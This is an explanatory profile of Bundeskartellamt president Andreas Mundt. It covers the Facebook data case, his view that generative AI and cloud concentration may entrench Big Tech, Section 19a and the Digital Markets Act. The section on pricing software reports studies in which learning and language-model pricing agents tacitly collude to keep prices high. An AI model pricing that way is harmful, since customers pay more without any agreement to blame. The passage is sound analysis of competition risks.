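# Andreas Mundt on competition oversight of Big Tech and generative AI

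## Who is Andreas Mundt, and what can the head of the Bundeskartellamt decide?

Andreas Mundt, a German lawyer, has been president of the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's federal competition authority, since 2009. The Bonn-based authority, often called the Federal Cartel Office in English, prosecutes cartels, reviews mergers and acts against companies that misuse their market power. Under Mundt, it has brought cases against Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook. Since 2023, he has also warned that generative AI, software that produces text, images and code, may entrench the largest technology companies.

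Such warnings are not decisions of the Bundeskartellamt, because its head does not decide cases.

### Career

Mundt was born in Bonn in 1960 and studied law there and in Lausanne. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *President & Vice President*, he joined the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs in 1991, in a task force for the new eastern states, and from 1993 to 2000 worked on labor and social law for the parliamentary group of the Free Democrats, a pro-market liberal party. He moved to the Bundeskartellamt in 2000. He first worked there on cases involving banks, lotteries and card payments, according to re:publica's *Andreas Mundt*. He was running the international unit by 2001 and the General Policy Division by 2005, and he became president in 2009.

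Mundt has sat on the bureau of the OECD's Competition Committee since 2010, according to the International Bar Association's *Speaker details*, and he chaired the steering group of the International Competition Network (ICN) from 2013 to May 2025. More than 140 competition agencies belong to the ICN. Their officials compare experience in working groups and at a yearly conference, and can agree on recommended practices. The network cannot open an investigation, fine a company or force a member to follow a recommendation. When he handed the chair to Andrea Marván, the head of Mexico's authority, Mundt attributed the network's strength to the direct connection between its members, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *ICN Annual Conference in Edinburgh (#ICN25) from 7 to 9 May 2025* (2025).

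### What the authority can do, and who decides

Apart from the ban on cartels, two of the authority's powers matter for large technology companies.

Under merger control rules, companies planning a sufficiently large takeover must notify the authority first, and its officials then assess how the deal would affect competition. If it threatens to impede competition significantly, they must prohibit it or clear it only subject to conditions. The review comes before the takeover because a merger is hard to undo.

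Abuse control deals with power that a company already has. German law allows a company to be dominant, and it may well have become so by being better than its rivals. But a dominant company faces little pressure from competitors, so the law limits its conduct in ways that don't apply to smaller companies. It may not use its position to shut out rivals or to exploit customers through excessive prices or unfair terms. Since 2021, Section 19a of the German Competition Act (GWB) has added a special version of these rules for a few very large digital groups.

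Mundt does not apply these rules himself. In June 2024 the authority had 13 decision divisions, most of them responsible for particular sectors of the economy. According to the Bundeskartellamt, a division's chair and two senior case handlers decide each case by majority, and the president cannot give them instructions. The economics ministry, to which the authority formally belongs, cannot do so either. The president organizes the authority's internal work and represents it in public. A case about AI would normally go to the 7th Decision Division, headed by Birgit Krueger, which took on cloud computing and AI when the Bundeskartellamt (2025) reassigned responsibilities in May 2025.

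D'Kart's *Adventskalender 2026* (2026), a post on the competition law blog of Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, describes the president as sole ruler of the authority but with no say over its most important decisions. The president can still exert influence through appearances abroad, the press, and ideas for new legislation. The General Policy Division, which Mundt once led, supports these efforts by assisting the president and taking part in reforms of competition law.

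In late May 2026 the German government proposed changes to competition law that included exempting more mergers from review. Mundt objected publicly, telling an event that many companies were waiting for the notification criteria to rise before doing deals that would raise concerns today (MLex, 2026). His objection was part of a legislative debate and did not block or clear any merger. Börsen-Zeitung's *AI as an accelerant for market concentration* quotes him describing AI as "an accelerant of the first order" at the presentation of the authority's 2023/24 annual report. That statement doesn't require any company to change anything either. To impose such a requirement, a decision division has to open a case, establish the facts and issue an order that survives in court.

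### The Facebook case

The case that best explains how Mundt thinks about technology companies began on 2 March 2016, when the Bundeskartellamt (2016) announced that it was investigating Facebook's terms of service. It suspected that the terms broke data protection law, and that imposing them might also be an abuse of a dominant position. Mundt's reasoning at the time was fairly modest. He argued that user data are hugely important to a service funded by advertising, so the authority had to examine whether consumers knew enough about what Facebook collected.

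Companies of any size can break privacy law, and most breaches have nothing to do with competition. Within two weeks, *German Facebook probe links data protection and competition policy* (2016), a blog post from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, noted that the connection between the suspected infringement and Facebook's market power was unclear. The authority spent nearly three years trying to establish that connection.

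Anyone who wanted a Facebook account had to accept that the company could also gather data about them outside Facebook. Some of it came from the group's other services, such as WhatsApp and Instagram, and the rest came from outside websites and apps that had built in Facebook's tools. If a news site had a "Like" button, data began to flow to Facebook when the page loaded, whether or not the visitor clicked the button. Facebook's analytics tool collected data without showing visitors any Facebook symbol. Facebook could then attach all of this data to the person's account.

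The Bundeskartellamt considered Facebook dominant in the market it defined as social networks for private users in Germany. Facebook had 23 million daily users there, a share of more than 95 percent, as well as more than 80 percent of monthly users and more than 50 percent of registered users, according to the official case summary, *Facebook, Exploitative business terms pursuant to Section 19(1) GWB* (2019). The authority treated daily use as the best measure because people value a network on which others are active.

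Facebook disputed this on the day of the announcement. Its company post, *Why We Disagree With the Bundeskartellamt* (Cunnane and Shanbhag, 2019), pointed out that over 40 percent of German social media users were not on Facebook and that the company competed with YouTube, Snapchat and Twitter. The objection has some force, since a market that leaves out YouTube and Twitter is narrow. But the authority had also tested a wider market and found that, even with those services included, the Facebook group's combined share would be far above the level at which German law presumes dominance, partly because the group also owned Instagram and WhatsApp. Rivals were also disappearing. StudiVZ, once the German market leader, had failed, and Google was closing Google+.

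**The legal theory.** The order rested on Section 19(1) GWB, the general ban on abusing a dominant position, and the argument ran in four steps:

1. A dominant company can abuse its position through unfair contract terms as well as through high prices.
2. To judge whether terms are unfair, a competition authority may borrow standards from other laws that protect the weaker party to a contract. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had accepted this in earlier cases, one about a pension fund and one brought by the speed skater Claudia Pechstein.
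3. Data protection law is such a standard, because it exists to let people decide freely what happens to their data. The relevant law was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018.
4. Facebook's terms failed that standard. The company did not need the outside data to provide its service, its interest in them did not outweigh the users' interests, and consent was not voluntary if refusing it meant losing access to the network.

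The fourth step closes much of the gap that Bruegel noticed. Market power makes the consent worthless because users cannot easily take their friends to another network, so "agree or leave" is not a real choice.

In *Implications of the German Facebook Decision*, slides for a talk in Brussels, Mundt (2019) later distinguished a vertical harm to users, who lose control over their data, from a horizontal harm to competitors, who cannot gather comparable data. The vertical harm matters for free services because, on this theory, a company can exploit users even if it charges them nothing.

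The Bundeskartellamt decided the Facebook case on 6 February 2019 and announced the decision the next day. The file number, B6-22/16, shows that the 6th Decision Division was responsible, although most people connect the case with Mundt. Facebook could still require users to accept the processing of data from Facebook itself, and WhatsApp and Instagram could still collect data for their own purposes. But Facebook could attach data from those services, or from outside websites, to a Facebook account only if the user agreed, and it could not lock out anyone who refused. The order kept the company whole but separated its data, which Mundt called "an internal divestiture of Facebook's data" (Bundeskartellamt, 2019).

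The Bundeskartellamt did not fine Facebook. In a background paper, the Bundeskartellamt (2019) explained that it aimed to change future behavior, and that administrative proceedings suit complex and legally uncertain cases better than fine proceedings do. It gave Facebook twelve months to stop the practice and four months to propose how.

When Mundt announced the order, he called data the essential factor in establishing Facebook's dominance. In its case summary, however, the authority put the weight on network effects, because people join the network their friends are on and then find it hard to leave. It described access to data as a further barrier to entry, one that adds to Facebook's advantage by improving the service and its advertising. The decision is therefore good support for the view that data reinforce a dominant position, but weaker support for the view that they create one.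 StudiVZ probably lost to Facebook mainly because its users' friends had moved.

### The objection, and eight years of proceedings

Facebook's most serious objection concerned jurisdiction. Cunnane and Shanbhag argued that the GDPR gives data protection regulators the job of judging compliance, which in Facebook's case meant the Irish Data Protection Commission. They said that if a German competition authority could apply the same rules in its own way, the European system would become less uniform, and people's rights would depend on the size of the company they dealt with.

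The second half of that argument is weaker, because the purpose of abuse control is to treat dominant companies differently. The first half raised a real legal question. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, no authority before this order had used data protection rules as the primary basis for a prohibition under competition law. The Bundeskartellamt replied that the GDPR does not reserve the application of its rules to data protection regulators, since consumer organizations and competitors can already rely on them in the civil courts. It added that it had worked closely with data protection authorities, which supported the case.

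Facebook appealed the order, and in August 2019 the Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court suspended it while the appeal was pending. In June 2020 the Federal Court of Justice lifted the suspension. In March 2021 the Düsseldorf court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union several questions, including whether a competition authority may interpret the GDPR when it weighs interests in a competition case. On 4 July 2023 the EU court ruled that an authority may do so.

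That answer disposed of the jurisdictional objection, but the Düsseldorf court never ruled on the order itself. The company, by then called Meta, had been negotiating with the authority all along, and on 10 October 2024 the two sides ended the dispute. Meta withdrew its appeal, which made the 2019 order final, and the authority closed the file. By then Meta had introduced or promised several changes, which the Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024) lists:

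- An accounts center lets users choose whether to link services such as Facebook and Instagram.
- New settings let them keep data from outside websites and apps separate, and they can still use their Facebook login elsewhere if they do.
- Users who had agreed to the combination in the past see prominent notices with links to the new options.
- Meta still combines some data for security purposes whatever the user chooses, but only for a limited period.

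The authority said the package was sufficient to close the case but did not remove every competition concern. It added that others, notably the European Commission, could now take over, since the EU's Digital Markets Act contains a rule on combining data, which draws on the Facebook case.

All this took 8 years and 7 months, according to the German government's report to parliament, *Bericht gemäß § 19a Absatz 4 des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026). The authority took 2 years and 11 months to reach its decision, court review up to the EU judgment took another 4 years and 5 months, and reaching the settlement took a further 15 months. Users first got the accounts center in 2023, more than four years after the order. The process was very slow for a market in which a leading network can lose its users within a few years, and the government cites the case as an example of the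 delays it wanted Section 19a to shorten.

Mundt still regards the Facebook case as a success. In a January 2023 interview for Bloomberg News' *German Google Data Probe Targets Heart Of Digital Dominance*, he called it his "favorite" case because it joined data protection and competition. He argued that cases about data processing get at the roots of dominance and explain why a company becomes an ecosystem. When the case closed in 2024, he described the decision as groundbreaking, pointing to users' greater control, the EU judgment and the legislation it had inspired. The case's legal effects are easier to establish than its economic ones. Meta changed its consent screens, but nothing in the authority's closing statement indicates that Facebook lost market power as a result.

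### Retirement

On 30 November 2026, the blog D'Kart announced that Mundt's term was running out and that he would retire after 17 years as head of the authority. The post gives no exact date and names no successor, but says news of the succession will follow in the blog's Advent calendar.

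## How does Mundt think AI could weaken competition?

Mundt argues that making generative AI takes resources that the largest technology companies already own, and that selling it could give those companies a new way to keep customers from leaving. He has made this argument in pieces since 2023, mostly in interviews and at press conferences.

### Servers, data and capital

Mundt told Reuters in October 2023 that "the danger is very great," in an interview carried in BusinessLIVE's *German antitrust head warns AI may boost dominance of big tech*. He explained that AI needs powerful servers and vast amounts of data above all, and that the big internet companies have both.

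Servers matter because training a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which many applications are built, requires thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. Few companies own that many. Most others rent them from cloud providers, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, known as hyperscalers. In GCR's *A Q&A with Andreas Mundt*, published in January 2025, Mundt called the cloud "the infrastructure for AI" and said it was hard to imagine successful language models that do not rely on hyperscalers. A young AI company may therefore have to rent its servers from a group that sells competing models. Mundt also said that the companies with the largest clouds have an enormous amount of data.

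Mundt named capital as a third resource in an interview with the business daily Handelsblatt, which osna.fm's *AI Competition Concerns Emerge in Europe* summarizes. He had already pointed to the scale of spending at a press conference in June 2024, when Big Tech and the chip designer Nvidia accounted for two-thirds of global investment in AI, according to Börsen-Zeitung. The three resources also help build one another. Google's search advertising pays for the servers used to train a model, which then goes into the search engine, whose users produce more data.

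### Closed ecosystems

At the same press conference, Mundt argued that the large US companies had so far been "only" gatekeepers, which controlled access to other businesses but still let customers through. He predicted that AI would replace the gate with closed ecosystems that give consumers less choice. He also called AI a "first-class fire accelerator", as translated in Bloomberg's *AI Will Fuel Antitrust Fires, Big Tech's German Nemesis Warns* (2024).

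Mundt's prediction depends on something like the following example, which is not his own. A traveler who searches for a hotel today gets a list of links and may well end up on a booking site that the search company doesn't own. An AI assistant can compare the hotels and make the booking itself, so the traveler never sees the other sites. If the assistant also has access to the traveler's emails, calendar and payment details, switching to another one becomes a nuisance.

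In the milder official version, Bundeskartellamt (2024), Mundt warned of a great risk that digital markets would become more concentrated and that power would increase "from chips to front end" (the front end is the part of a service that users see). Bloomberg reported at the time that the authority had not opened an AI-specific investigation, although his concerns played a role in its pending decision on whether to put Microsoft under stricter supervision. Mundt said the authorities were "on a learning curve".

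Mundt doesn't regard the outcome as certain. In the Reuters interview, he said that AI was still open to competition, and that a smaller provider's models could become so popular that they developed into a kind of operating system, a new platform. The authority's activity report for 2023/24, Bundeskartellamt (2025), says that start-ups with promising models bring competition to markets otherwise dominated by a few large groups. In the Handelsblatt interview, Mundt granted that foundation models compete with one another to some degree, but he considered this a limited part of the market. WEKO, the Swiss competition authority, similarly writes in *Künstliche Intelligenz und das Jahr 2025* (2026) that AI can lower barriers to entry, but that whether it does depends on market structure, access to key resources and the conduct of powerful companies.

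### The G7 statement and the expert meeting

Much of this is now the common view of competition authorities. On 4 October 2024, representatives of the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Commission adopted a joint statement on AI and competition in Rome. Bundeskartellamt's *G7 competition summit in Rome* (2024) lists the risks they identified:

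- A few powerful suppliers, some of them already active at several levels of the market, control the crucial inputs for AI.
- Companies can extend their market power into adjacent markets.
- Cooperation between Big Tech and smaller AI firms could weaken competition.

The participants also agreed on principles such as fair competition, open access to markets and sufficient choice. Mundt said that competition problems can "increase exponentially" in AI. The statement records the harm that the authorities feared, but their agreement does not prove that it has occurred.

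In June 2025 the Bundeskartellamt held its own expert meeting on AI, with participants from industry. According to the law firm Shoosmiths (2025), they discussed the difficulties of competing with the major cloud providers, competition in foundation models, data as a barrier to entry, cooperation between AI and cloud companies, and the development of applications. European technology companies complained that the hyperscalers' large datasets and access to the graphics chips used for AI put smaller developers at a disadvantage, according to Briefly's *Germany asks if US hyperscalers hold keys to AI kingdom*, a summary of a report in The Register. The complaint may be valid, but these companies have a commercial interest in the outcome.

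Afterwards the authority warned that smaller rivals could become dependent on Big Tech for cloud services and data. MLex's *AI markets must stay open in view of Big Tech's clout* (2025) reports that Mundt called it essential to identify potential abuses early. The authority promised to monitor developments closely.

The British group Foxglove and 13 other civil society organizations want considerably more, and have asked the Bundeskartellamt for a sector inquiry, which examines a whole market rather than one company's conduct. Such inquiries used to end with a report, but since November 2023 the authority has been able to follow one with orders, even if no company has broken the law. As a last resort, it can break up companies with market power. In Foxglove's *Germany competition regulator says its "crucial to identify potential abuses"*, the campaigners propose splitting off the cloud businesses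 of Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet, separating the ownership of foundation models from that of cloud platforms, and requiring AI products to be accessible on all Big Tech platforms. The Bundeskartellamt replied with the same list of risks it gave after its expert meeting, but did not promise an inquiry.

Even an inquiry might not lead to quick results. The authority can issue such orders only after showing that competition has been significantly disrupted for three years and will probably remain so for another two. Cloud computing is old enough to meet that test. The test is harder to meet for AI assistants because most of the products are young and the leading ones change quickly.

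Mundt has a reason for wanting to act early. In June 2026 he said that regulators "do not have a clue" how to deal with markets where harmful mergers have already gone through, according to MLex. He was talking about mergers in general, many of them local or regional, but if he is right, waiting for clear proof of harm in AI would be risky too. He was still watching AI in August 2026, along with online pricing and private equity firms that buy up many small companies, he told Crofts (2026) in *Inside Mundt's mission to keep Germany on top of competition challenges*.

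### Remedies outside competition law

At the June 2024 press conference, Mundt said he needed no new tools against abuses in a digital economy dominated by AI. But he thinks competition law can't solve the problem alone. Although an authority can stop a powerful company from excluding rivals, it can't create them.

Mundt proposes a capital markets union, which would remove barriers between the EU's national financial markets so that savings and investment funds could move more easily across borders. He argues that this would make European start-ups easier to finance. They might then not have to turn to a large American platform for money, but the union alone would not reduce their need for that platform's servers. Mundt also told GCR that he would support a European cloud system able to compete with the US hyperscalers, and that this would be "an excellent piece of industrial policy".

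That is an unusual position for a competition official, since industrial policy often means that governments favor particular companies. But Mundt opposes weakening merger control so that European companies can grow by buying each other, which he called "completely short-sighted". His distinction makes sense because a publicly supported cloud would add a competitor, while a merger of existing providers would remove one. The new cloud would still have to be good and cheap enough for customers to choose it.

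Mundt also worries that laws not aimed at competition could weaken it. According to osna.fm, he warned in the Handelsblatt interview that the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, could reinforce existing market structures, much as he thinks the GDPR burdens small companies more than large ones. Such laws can burden small companies more because part of the cost of compliance is fixed. If compliance costs 500,000 euros a year, for example, that is 10 percent of revenue for a start-up with sales of 5 million euros, but 0.001 percent for a group with sales of 50 billion euros.

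The real difference is smaller than in this example, because the AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply only to the most powerful ones. But a start-up that builds software for screening job applicants faces much the same requirements as a large competitor. Mundt's position on the GDPR also involves some tension, since the GDPR served as the legal standard in the Facebook case, though a law can restrain a dominant company and still burden its smaller rivals more heavily.

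The economist Achim Wambach, president of the research institute ZEW, similarly argues in *The AI Act Shouldn't Stifle the Market Dynamics* that Europe should improve market conditions for its own companies rather than rely on regulation alone.

### The Commission on Competition and AI

In 2025 the German government set up an expert commission on competition and AI, the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, at the economics ministry. When it began, co-chair Rupprecht Podszun, a competition lawyer at the University of Düsseldorf, wanted it to concentrate on how to break dependencies on single providers, according to heise online's *AI and Competition*. Its final report, *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit*, appeared in April 2026.

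The commission agrees with Mundt on the main points. It tells the government to distinguish strictly between rules that make fair competition possible, such as competition law and the EU's Digital Markets Act, and rules with other aims that sometimes require disproportionate effort, such as the GDPR and the AI Act. It wants the government to support enforcement of the first group and simplify the second, for instance by allowing longer transition periods under the AI Act. Like Mundt, the commission wants European cloud infrastructure, and it insists that this be competitive in technology and price.

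The commission goes further than Mundt on two matters. Mundt saw no need for new tools in 2024, but the commission wants to bring AI applications under the Digital Markets Act and adapt the law's obligations to AI and cloud services. It also asks for closer scrutiny of mergers, passive shareholdings, AI partnerships and acqui-hires, in which a company hires a start-up's staff instead of buying the start-up. A capital markets union would mainly mobilize private money, whereas the commission proposes a state fund of about 300 billion euros for 2026 to 2035, also open to private investors.

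The commission's members included the head of T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT services company, and a co-head of Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the retail group that owns Lidl. Both companies sell cloud services and could profit if the German state commits to buying European AI infrastructure, as the commission recommends. That is a reason for caution about the spending proposals, but it matters less for the commission's analysis of market power, because the Bundeskartellamt had made the same analysis without the commission.

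### How the argument fares in late 2026

Mundt speaks of growing power "from chips to front end", but the evidence differs a good deal from one level to the next.

Nvidia is a powerful supplier of AI chips, but it is not one of the old platform groups. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which gives model developers an alternative to Nvidia but also ties them more closely to those two companies' clouds. Even so, in April 2026 the Commission on Competition and AI called for a strategy to diversify and replace chips.

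Mundt's case is strongest in the cloud market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold more than 65 percent of the EU market, according to Tech Policy Press' *Cloud Services Face Scrutiny Under the Digital Markets Act*, while the share of European providers fell from 26 to 10 percent between 2017 and 2020. That decline came before the generative AI boom, which has since brought new demand to an already concentrated market. A high combined share doesn't prove abuse, because three large providers can compete hard with each other. Much depends on whether customers can switch providers, which Mundt has said his office is examining, according to osna.fm's *Cloud Giants Face Antitrust Scrutiny*.

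Mundt's argument looks weakest for AI models. Of the three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, only Google belongs to an old platform group. Anthropic and OpenAI started without a search engine or a social network, so building a leading model evidently did not require a large store of user data. Servers and money do not guarantee success either. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have plenty of both, and none is among the top three.

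Companies can also download open-weight models and run them without depending on the developer. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that these models trail the best closed models by months rather than years.

But Anthropic and OpenAI still depend on the hyperscalers. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and all three supply computing power. Mundt's remark to GCR that successful language models would rely on hyperscalers has therefore held up well. The two companies have, however, disproved the stronger claim that such reliance keeps newcomers from the top. It probably helps them that they can make several suppliers compete for their business. A smaller developer that spends much less on computing has less bargaining power.

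**Applications.** New companies are entering. In the foreword to the commission's report, economics minister Katherina Reiche writes that more than 3,500 start-ups were founded in Germany in 2025, and that 27 percent of start-ups have a connection to AI, more than three times the share three years earlier. The figures don't show how many of the new companies will last. Many will build on someone else's model and cloud, and they may not survive if a large platform copies their product or changes its terms.

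OpenAI was a newcomer, but its chatbot, ChatGPT, became so popular that it began to turn into a platform. This fits the alternative Mundt described in 2023 better than his 2024 warning. ChatGPT's rise is good for competition with Google, but it would be less good if users then found it just as hard to leave OpenAI. A closed ecosystem would harm users whether or not an established technology company owned it.

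### Pricing software

AI could also weaken competition in markets where no technology company is dominant. Many businesses use software that monitors competitors' prices and adjusts their own, which could keep prices high.

Two hypothetical shops sell the same product, which costs them 6 euros a unit. Their 100 daily customers go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. At a price of 10 euros, each shop sells 50 units and makes a profit of 200 euros a day. If one cuts its price to 9 euros, it gets all 100 customers and makes 300 euros. Once the other matches the cut, each makes only 150 euros.

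Whether the price cut is worthwhile depends on how fast the competitor reacts. If the competitor takes a week, the first shop gains an extra 700 euros before its profits fall. If software reacts within an hour and the shops are open ten hours a day, the gain is only about 10 euros, and after that the shop earns less than before. So neither shop has much reason to cut its price, and customers keep paying 10 euros.

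The owners may have agreed to hold the price and set their software to do so, in which case they have formed an illegal cartel. But each program may also have learned independently that price cuts are unprofitable. Customers are equally badly off in both cases, but the ban on cartels applies only if there is some form of agreement or coordination, and a company is generally free to adapt to what it sees its competitors doing.

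Mundt has long held that software does not relieve a company of responsibility. He said so in 2018, after Lufthansa's fares rose following the collapse of its rival Air Berlin. In November 2019 the Bundeskartellamt and its French counterpart, the Autorité de la concurrence, published *Algorithms and Competition*, which distinguishes three situations. Companies can use algorithms to carry out an ordinary cartel, coordinate through a third party such as a shared software supplier, or use separate algorithms that end up aligning prices without human contact. The two authorities considered existing law sufficient for the cases known at the time, but left open how to treat self-learning programs that reach high prices on their own.

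Research has since made that last possibility more plausible. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts, without communicating. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents based on language models also set high prices, and that seemingly harmless changes in the instructions could alter the result considerably.

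Simulated markets are simpler than real ones, so evidence from German gas stations is particularly valuable. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. The researchers could not observe adoption directly, so they inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behavior. Still, one would expect this pattern if the software had led the stations to compete less hard with each other.

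Canada opened a public consultation on pricing algorithms in 2025, according to the G7's *2025 compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2025), and the Swiss competition authority has said it will take up cases where there are signs of algorithmic collusion. Germany may be better equipped than most to deal with prices that stay high without an agreement, because its competition authority can now intervene after a sector inquiry without proving an infringement. Mundt told GCR that he had in mind using these powers in complex sectors with few companies and a possibility of "tacit collusion", meaning coordination without an agreement. The first proceeding under these powers opened in March 2025 and concerns the wholesale fuel market.

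## How does Section 19a apply to Big Tech's AI, and how does it differ from the EU's Digital Markets Act?

Section 19a allows the Bundeskartellamt to act against any product of five technology groups, including their AI products. The authority has used it in cases about retail prices, maps and an older voice assistant, but no publicly known case has targeted generative AI. The duties in the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) apply without a separate case, but only to services the European Commission has named. In April 2026 these included no AI assistant or cloud service.

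### Designation

Section 19a works in two steps. First the authority must establish that a company is of "paramount significance for competition across markets", a finding known as designation. Only companies with substantial business as platforms or networks qualify, and the authority weighs five factors in particular:

- a dominant position in one or more markets
- financial strength or access to other resources
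- vertical integration and activity in related markets
- access to data that matter for competition
- importance for other companies' access to customers and suppliers

These factors cover the resources that Mundt considers decisive in AI, namely capital, data and computing infrastructure.

The authority doesn't have to show that a company has harmed competition in order to designate it. Amazon challenged its designation by arguing that it was mainly a retailer, and Apple by arguing that it mainly sold hardware. The Federal Court of Justice rejected both appeals. It held that a company need only have the means to endanger competition, and that operating systems count as platforms, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*. The court did agree with Apple that data that stay on a user's device, or that Apple stores only in encrypted form, don't count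 as data to which Apple has access. An AI assistant that runs entirely on a phone might therefore add little to the case for designating its maker.

The Bundeskartellamt announced its designation of Alphabet, Google's parent, on 5 January 2022, Meta on 4 May 2022, Amazon on 6 July 2022, Apple on 5 April 2023 and Microsoft on 30 September 2024, according to its *Microsoft also subject to extended abuse control pursuant to Section 19a GWB* (2024). Designations last five years, so Alphabet's expires around the end of 2026. In early December there was no public sign of a renewal. If the designation lapses, the authority must designate Alphabet again before issuing further Section 19a prohibitions against it.

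The authority cited AI among its reasons for designating Microsoft. It noted that Microsoft uses its AI assistant, Copilot, in many of its products. It also found that Microsoft's strong cloud business lets it form partnerships with AI developers such as OpenAI, sell their models through its cloud service Azure and build them into its own software. Mundt said that the growing use of cloud and AI made Microsoft's ecosystem "stronger and more closely interconnected than ever before". But the authority did not examine whether any of this was illegal, and it left open whether it would investigate specific practices.

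### Prohibited conduct

A designated company faces prohibitions only if the authority takes a second step, in which it can prohibit types of conduct that the law lists. These include favoring the company's own products, tying one product to another, making a service conditional on consent to combining data, and preventing competitors' products from working with the company's own. The company can defend its conduct as objectively justified, but it has to prove this itself.

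In ordinary abuse control, officials usually have to define a market and show that the company dominates it. Mundt told GCR that Section 19a provides "reliable theories of harm" and saves the authority from defining markets again in every case. The rule on tying can also apply where the company isn't dominant, which is useful in AI because a large group can enter a new market long before it dominates it.

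Appeals against Section 19a decisions go directly to the Federal Court of Justice, the only court that hears them. Facebook's appeal against the 2019 order started one level lower, in Düsseldorf.

### Speed

The Bundesregierung, Germany's federal government, gave the following figures in the economics ministry's report of April 2026:

- The five designations took less than 15 months on average, and none took 22 months. Lawmakers had expected two years.
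- The court reviews of the Amazon and Apple designations took 21 and 23 months.
- The authority had conducted seven proceedings about specific conduct. It had fully completed three, all against Alphabet, and largely completed a fourth, against Meta.
- The completed conduct proceedings took 26 months on average.

The government concludes that Section 19a has sped up enforcement. This is fairly convincing for the court stage, although both court reviews concerned designations, not prohibitions. It is less clear whether the authority now works faster. It needed 35 months to decide the Facebook case under the old rules. For a newly designated company, 15 months for the designation and 26 for the conduct case add up to 41 if one follows the other. The authority can save time by running the two in parallel, and one designation covers every case in the next five years.

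The average also leaves out the hardest cases. Alphabet made or promised changes in all three completed proceedings, so the authority didn't have to defend a prohibition in court in any of them, whereas Amazon resisted.

Amazon sells goods on its German marketplace and hosts other sellers there. If it considers another seller's price too high, it may remove the offer or leave it out of the prominent shopping cart box. On 5 February 2026, the authority prohibited this practice except in special circumstances, such as price gouging, though the government's report still lists the case as pending. The decision came 43 months after Amazon's designation and rests on the ordinary abuse rules as well as Section 19a.

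Critics asked why a competition authority would defend higher prices. According to SZA's *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the First Half of 2026* (2026), Mundt answered that Amazon competes with the sellers whose prices it controls. Amazon could steer the price level on the marketplace and use it against other online shops, while sellers who couldn't cover their costs might have to leave. The argument is reasonable, though customers may lose some low prices in the short term.

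The authority also ordered Amazon to hand over 59 million euros in economic benefits from the practice, which is legally different from a fine. Amazon appealed, and by June 2026 the case was at the Federal Court of Justice (Nicolas, 2026, *Bundeskartellamt nimmt Apple und Amazon weiter ins Visier*). The judgment should show how well a Section 19a prohibition withstands a court challenge.

### Google's data and voice assistant

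Two of the Google cases bear on AI, although neither was about a generative model.

The first concerned Google's ability to combine what it learned about a person in one service with data from its other services and from outside sources. Since October 2023, binding commitments have required Google to give users more choice about this. The commitments apply to more than 25 services that the DMA's data rules do not cover, including Gmail, Contacts and Google Assistant, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Proceedings against Alphabet/Google*.

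An assistant becomes more useful, and harder to replace, when it can use its user's emails and contacts. The commitments let users limit that advantage, but they don't give competitors the same data, and many people may agree because the combined service is more convenient.

In the second case, Google offered carmakers Google Maps, the Play app store and Google Assistant for their dashboard systems only as a bundle. It also paid some carmakers a share of its advertising revenue on condition that they did not pre-install another voice assistant, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Google Automotive Services proceeding*.

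The navigation company TomTom had complained, and in June 2023 the authority sent Google its objections. *Google's Automotive Services under the Scope of Section 19a ARC* (Loser, 2023) connects these objections with several types of conduct on the Section 19a list. In April 2025 Google committed to licensing the three services separately, dropping the payment conditions and making its services work with those of other companies. These commitments generally run for eight years. In a parallel case, Google agreed to let business customers combine its map services with those of competitors.

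The effects reach beyond Germany. The Bundeskartellamt pointed out that registration rules for cars are the same across the EU and that manufacturers prefer to develop one system for many countries.

The government says the authority acted just in time, before the market tipped toward Google, but that is hard to verify. *Bundeskartellamt prüft Googles Kartendienste für Autos* (Hesse, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the authority was looking into Google's car services again, asking car makers and map companies about a new software kit. The kit contains map data, place search, navigation and traffic information, and the authority wants to know whether Google offers them only together. Google has announced a new program for car makers, which may or may not remove the concern. The 2025 commitments separated Maps from the assistant and the app store, but a company can also bundle the parts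 of a single service.

### A hypothetical AI case

Suppose a designated group sells the dominant office software for 20 euros per employee a month. It adds an AI assistant, raises the price to 25 euros and stops selling the version without the assistant. A competitor offers its own assistant for 8 euros.

If the group sold its assistant separately for 5 euros, a customer would choose the competitor's product if it were worth at least 3 euros more to them. With the bundle, the customer has already paid for the group's assistant and saves nothing by not using it. The competitor's product now has to be worth 8 euros more, so it may fail to sell even if it is better.

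Under Section 19a, the authority would have to show that the company ties two products together and that this hinders competitors, but it would not have to prove again that the office software is dominant. The company would probably reply that the assistant is a feature, like a spell checker, and that the software works better with it. Whether the assistant is a feature or a separate product would be the hardest question in the case. It would count against the company that an earlier version of the software had no assistant and that competitors sell assistants on their own.

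The authority could order the group to bring back the 20-euro version. It could also require the group to let other assistants work with its documents, as Google had to open up its car services. But if the case took the average 26 months, most customers might have settled on an assistant by then.

### How the DMA differs

The DMA has applied since May 2023. The companies it binds are called gatekeepers, and the services their duties cover are called core platform services.

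| | Section 19a | Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft | The same five, plus Booking and ByteDance |
| Services | In principle all services of the group | 23 named services (April 2026) |
| Enforcement | Bundeskartellamt | European Commission |
| Start of duties | With a decision in an individual case | Automatically, after a transition period |
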